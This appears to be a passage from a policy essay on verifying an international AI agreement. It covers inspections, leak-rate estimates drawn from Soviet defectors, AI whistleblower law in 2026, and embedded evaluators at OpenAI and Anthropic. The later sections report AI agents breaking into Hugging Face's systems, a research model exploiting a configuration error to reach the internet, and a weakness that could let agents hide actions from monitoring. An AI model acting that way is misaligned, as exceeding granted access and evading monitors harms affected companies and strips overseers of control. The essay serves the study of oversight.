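Daley argued in August 2026 that improving these tools could make an agreement harder to reach. He built on Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections expose secrets as well as violations. An inspector who could confirm the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do military work. Better software would extract more information from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

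Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can collect, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Its rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, even with more sensitive instruments. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government derived its number from seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

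A well-designed system could tell inspectors whether forbidden training had taken place without giving them the underlying data. In Cankaya's design, inspectors would receive hashes and short verdicts, and the operator could check everything that went out. Daley also wants this property, which he calls "filterability", but he thinks nobody has shown that it would hold against a hostile state. Even the number of hashes arriving each hour would show how busy the servers are.

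The draft by Scher and colleagues would be more intrusive, at least at first, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. They accept that this could leak sensitive information and think the risk of human extinction justifies it. A government that shared their view of the danger might agree, but one that thought the danger remote would think it was getting little in return for letting foreign inspectors into its most valuable laboratories.

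Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. Governments that wanted only a warning might tolerate more doubt than governments relying on a ban. The warning would have to arrive before the run ended, because an operator can copy a finished model. This is a reason to combine Cankaya's sampling, which may uncover a false record months later, with power monitoring, which can raise an alarm during the run.

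### Is an agreement premature?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international agreement are premature. In his view, the Cuban Missile Crisis made nuclear agreements possible by giving American and Soviet leaders a common fear, and AI has produced no similar fear. He also doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set lasting limits. An existing arrangement on missile exports sets limits by range and payload, which directly describe a missile's capabilities, while the FLOP used in training is a much poorer guide to what a model can do.

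Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They want a draft ready in case that changes, and they would allow governments to revise the thresholds. As a precedent for starting early, Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He admits that two decades would be too long for AI and that those scientists worked within an established system of arms control.

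Lewis could answer that this justifies research but not a treaty. Each revision of a threshold would also reopen the bargaining, and he says that China used to propose limits in conventional arms talks that covered American weapons but not its own. His objection is strongest against a strict ban like Scher and colleagues' and weaker against joint experiments, which would show whether the checks work without committing anyone to a limit.

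He prefers to amend existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. He was writing after American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. The Convention is an obvious place to start addressing that danger, but it still has no inspectors.

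## Whether insiders would report secret AI training

Power meters and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. If a government trained a forbidden model elsewhere, the first good evidence might come from a person who worked on it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. But in the Soviet weapons programme, more than fifteen years passed before an insider of Pasechnik's rank spoke.

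### The leak estimate for a small project

Suppose that a secret AI project employs 500 people. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model, about four per million people per year, the chance of a leak in any one year is:

1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^500 ≈ 0.002

That is 0.2 per cent, and Biopreparat's rate of one defector per 465,000 person-years gives about half that. But both rates cover whole workforces, whereas most of the staff on a small AI project would probably know what they were training. The rate for Biopreparat staff with F clearance, roughly one defector per 3,300 person-years, might be a better match.

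| Leak rate | Chance in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One per 465,000 person-years (all Biopreparat staff) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 4.09 per million a year (Grimes's lowest) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 245 per million a year (FBI laboratory) | 12% | 31% |
| One per 3,300 person-years (cleared Biopreparat staff) | 14% | 37% |

Three years is about long enough to build a data centre and train a model in it. Even at the highest leak rate, a government would have better than even odds of finishing before anyone talked. A leak would also have to come early, because Pasechnik needed about six months to convince Western leaders, and 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one month.

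### Reasons to expect more leaks, or fewer

AI researchers disagree about the dangers of their work far more openly than Soviet biologists could. In 2026 staff at the leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at those companies. The same share of a 500-person project would be 40 to 50 people. But signing a petition is a much smaller step than exposing a state secret, and whoever ran the project would try not to hire anyone who had signed.

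Researchers also move between employers. Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, and two of her colleagues there had come from Anthropic and from Apollo Research, a safety organisation. People with careers like these know outsiders who would understand what they reported, whereas Pasechnik had to walk into an embassy.

Making the research illegal would change who did it. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can improve the most advanced AI, and guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If this is about right, a few hundred or a few thousand people would still be working, so a project with 500 people is plausible. Those who remained would have chosen to continue despite the law or been told to by their government, and they would be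 less likely than their former colleagues to report anything.

The project might also need far fewer people. AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and Scher expects their share to grow until computing power is the only essential input. With 50 people instead of 500, the highest rate in the table gives a yearly chance of only 1.5 per cent. He adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than would be acceptable with people, but this helps only where inspectors have access.

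### Matching the proposals to the reasons for silence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They consider the first two relatively simple, with good precedents. Unlike most of the technical checks, these two need no new technology. They are unsure how well any of the three would work. Whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie.

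Most of the specific proposals below are Scher's, set against the obstacles that kept Soviet scientists quiet.

| Obstacle in the Soviet programme | Proposal | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The KGB watched every institute | Secure reporting channels, some of them anonymous | In a small team, the content of a report may identify its source |
| Senior insiders had pay and privileges to lose | Cash rewards | Someone has to fund them |
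| Families stayed behind | Asylum that covers the family | The family still has to get out |
| Some staff did not know of the ban | Teaching researchers the rules and how to report breaches | The project's managers control what staff hear |
| Nobody outside could question staff freely | Interviews by inspectors | Staff can lie, or repeat a cover story they believe |
| Officials denied the programme | Statements of compliance signed by five or more employees | Honest signatories may know nothing |

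The model for rewards is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information brings in, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme funds itself because companies pay their fines. A government caught running a secret project probably wouldn't pay, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. They could afford to, since a reward of $100 million would be 2 per cent of the cost of a site with 100,000 chips.

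Rewards and asylum also attract people who make things up. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. An AI insider could at least bring evidence that others could check, such as code or the address of a building.

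Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researchers' own government might oversee the interviews to protect them from mistreatment. This seems a bad idea in the cases that matter most, since an official of the government under suspicion would be in the room. He also mentions lie detectors, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

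The signed statements should come from different divisions of an organisation. With invented numbers, if five people all knew about a forbidden project and each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign, the chance of at least one refusal would be:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

That would be a lot of risk for a cheater to take every few months. But the calculation doesn't hold if the project is compartmentalised, because people in other divisions could sign in good faith, much as most Soviet diplomats could sincerely deny the weapons programme. Scher accepts that a highly competent adversary could defeat this measure.

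He also suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI work a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. His precedent is from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages, so asking directly can produce a lot of information when the person asking wants it. In a state-run AI project, the leader would be giving the orders and so might not want it.

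None of this does much to make insiders report cheating if they think it is justified because a rival is cheating too. Pasechnik and Alibek both believed this for years, and Alibek changed his mind only after touring the American sites. Reciprocal inspections may therefore not only uncover violations but also make insiders more willing to report them.

### What the law protected by late 2026

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that this leaves out many AI risks, because creating them isn't illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to deal with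 a specific danger to the public, or security lapses that could let foreigners steal its technology. Grassley tried to rush the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An international agreement would also narrow the gap once Congress wrote it into law, because secret training would then be a crime.

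California already has such a law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The special protection covers only employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, and only at developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could therefore exceed the upper limit in the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers by up to a hundred times without coming under this law.

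The European Union's AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act does not ban training runs above a given size, and it exempts AI used only for military or national-security purposes, which is where a government would put a secret project.

China has no comparable law for AI staff. Its cybersecurity law lets anyone report threats to networks and requires officials to keep the person's name confidential, but this offers little protection if the officials are running the project. Passing state secrets to foreigners is a serious crime in China. American law is also harsh. Edward Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 because the United States charged him under the Espionage Act.

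### What AI insiders have disclosed

So far insiders at AI companies have mostly disclosed worries, working conditions and the terms of their contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had given Kokotajlo little protection, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

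The closest thing to a leak about secret training came in 2026, when someone told the news site The Information about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. The source has not come forward. Around the start of October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and they have denied being the source.

OpenAI said that it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during an investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details, that he had lost his job because of the way he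 communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the firings may discourage other staff from speaking whoever is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the firings and the way OpenAI described them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so. Still, an employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say has good reason to avoid saying anything that might be forbidden.

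### Two promises from September 2026

The AI companies also made promises that month, which offer a small test of how well outsiders can check what happens inside a developer. One came from OpenAI, which said it would pause training of its most capable models after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was continuing.

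No outsider seems to have confirmed either date. OpenAI's embedded evaluators had not started work, and an ordinary electricity bill would not have shown whether the power went to training or to serving customers. Detailed power readings might have, but nobody has reported taking any. At Krasnoyarsk, American satellites could at least show whether builders were still at work.

Outsiders also could not fully check the repairs. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this.

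Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
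| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | OpenAI rules on requests for more access |
| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can black out a few defined categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out | The same, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic has largely done what it said. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun to receive access, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture are off limits. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent because Anthropic pays it for the work and the two companies already run a joint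 business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 and will report which of its requests OpenAI refused.

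Apollo's terms show how hard it would be to use such a team as a reporting channel. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under those rules, the foreign visitors to Koltsovo in 1991 could not have published the technician's remark about smallpox without the institute's confirmation or independent evidence. They could usefully have said that the institute had declined to confirm something, but the technician would have needed approval to talk to them at all.

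The assignments are also too narrow to rule out secret training. METR's first study at OpenAI will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the evaluators may learn nothing about other runs. METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of learning about an unreported run, because an employee could mention it in casual conversation.

### Companies and rival states

The three researchers OpenAI fired were able to publish their letter under their own names and stay in their home country. A company that breaks its word also has to answer to courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. A court can order a company to produce its records and make its staff answer questions under oath. No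 court has that power over a rival government, and a government might also use secrecy laws to shield a company working for it from its own courts.

Embedded evaluators would also be harder to arrange. Anthropic gave METR desks and laptops because both are American organisations and Anthropic chose its guests. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to admit evaluators chosen by the other, and its security services would probably treat them as spies. Any employee seen talking to them would be in a position more like Alibek's than Korbak's.
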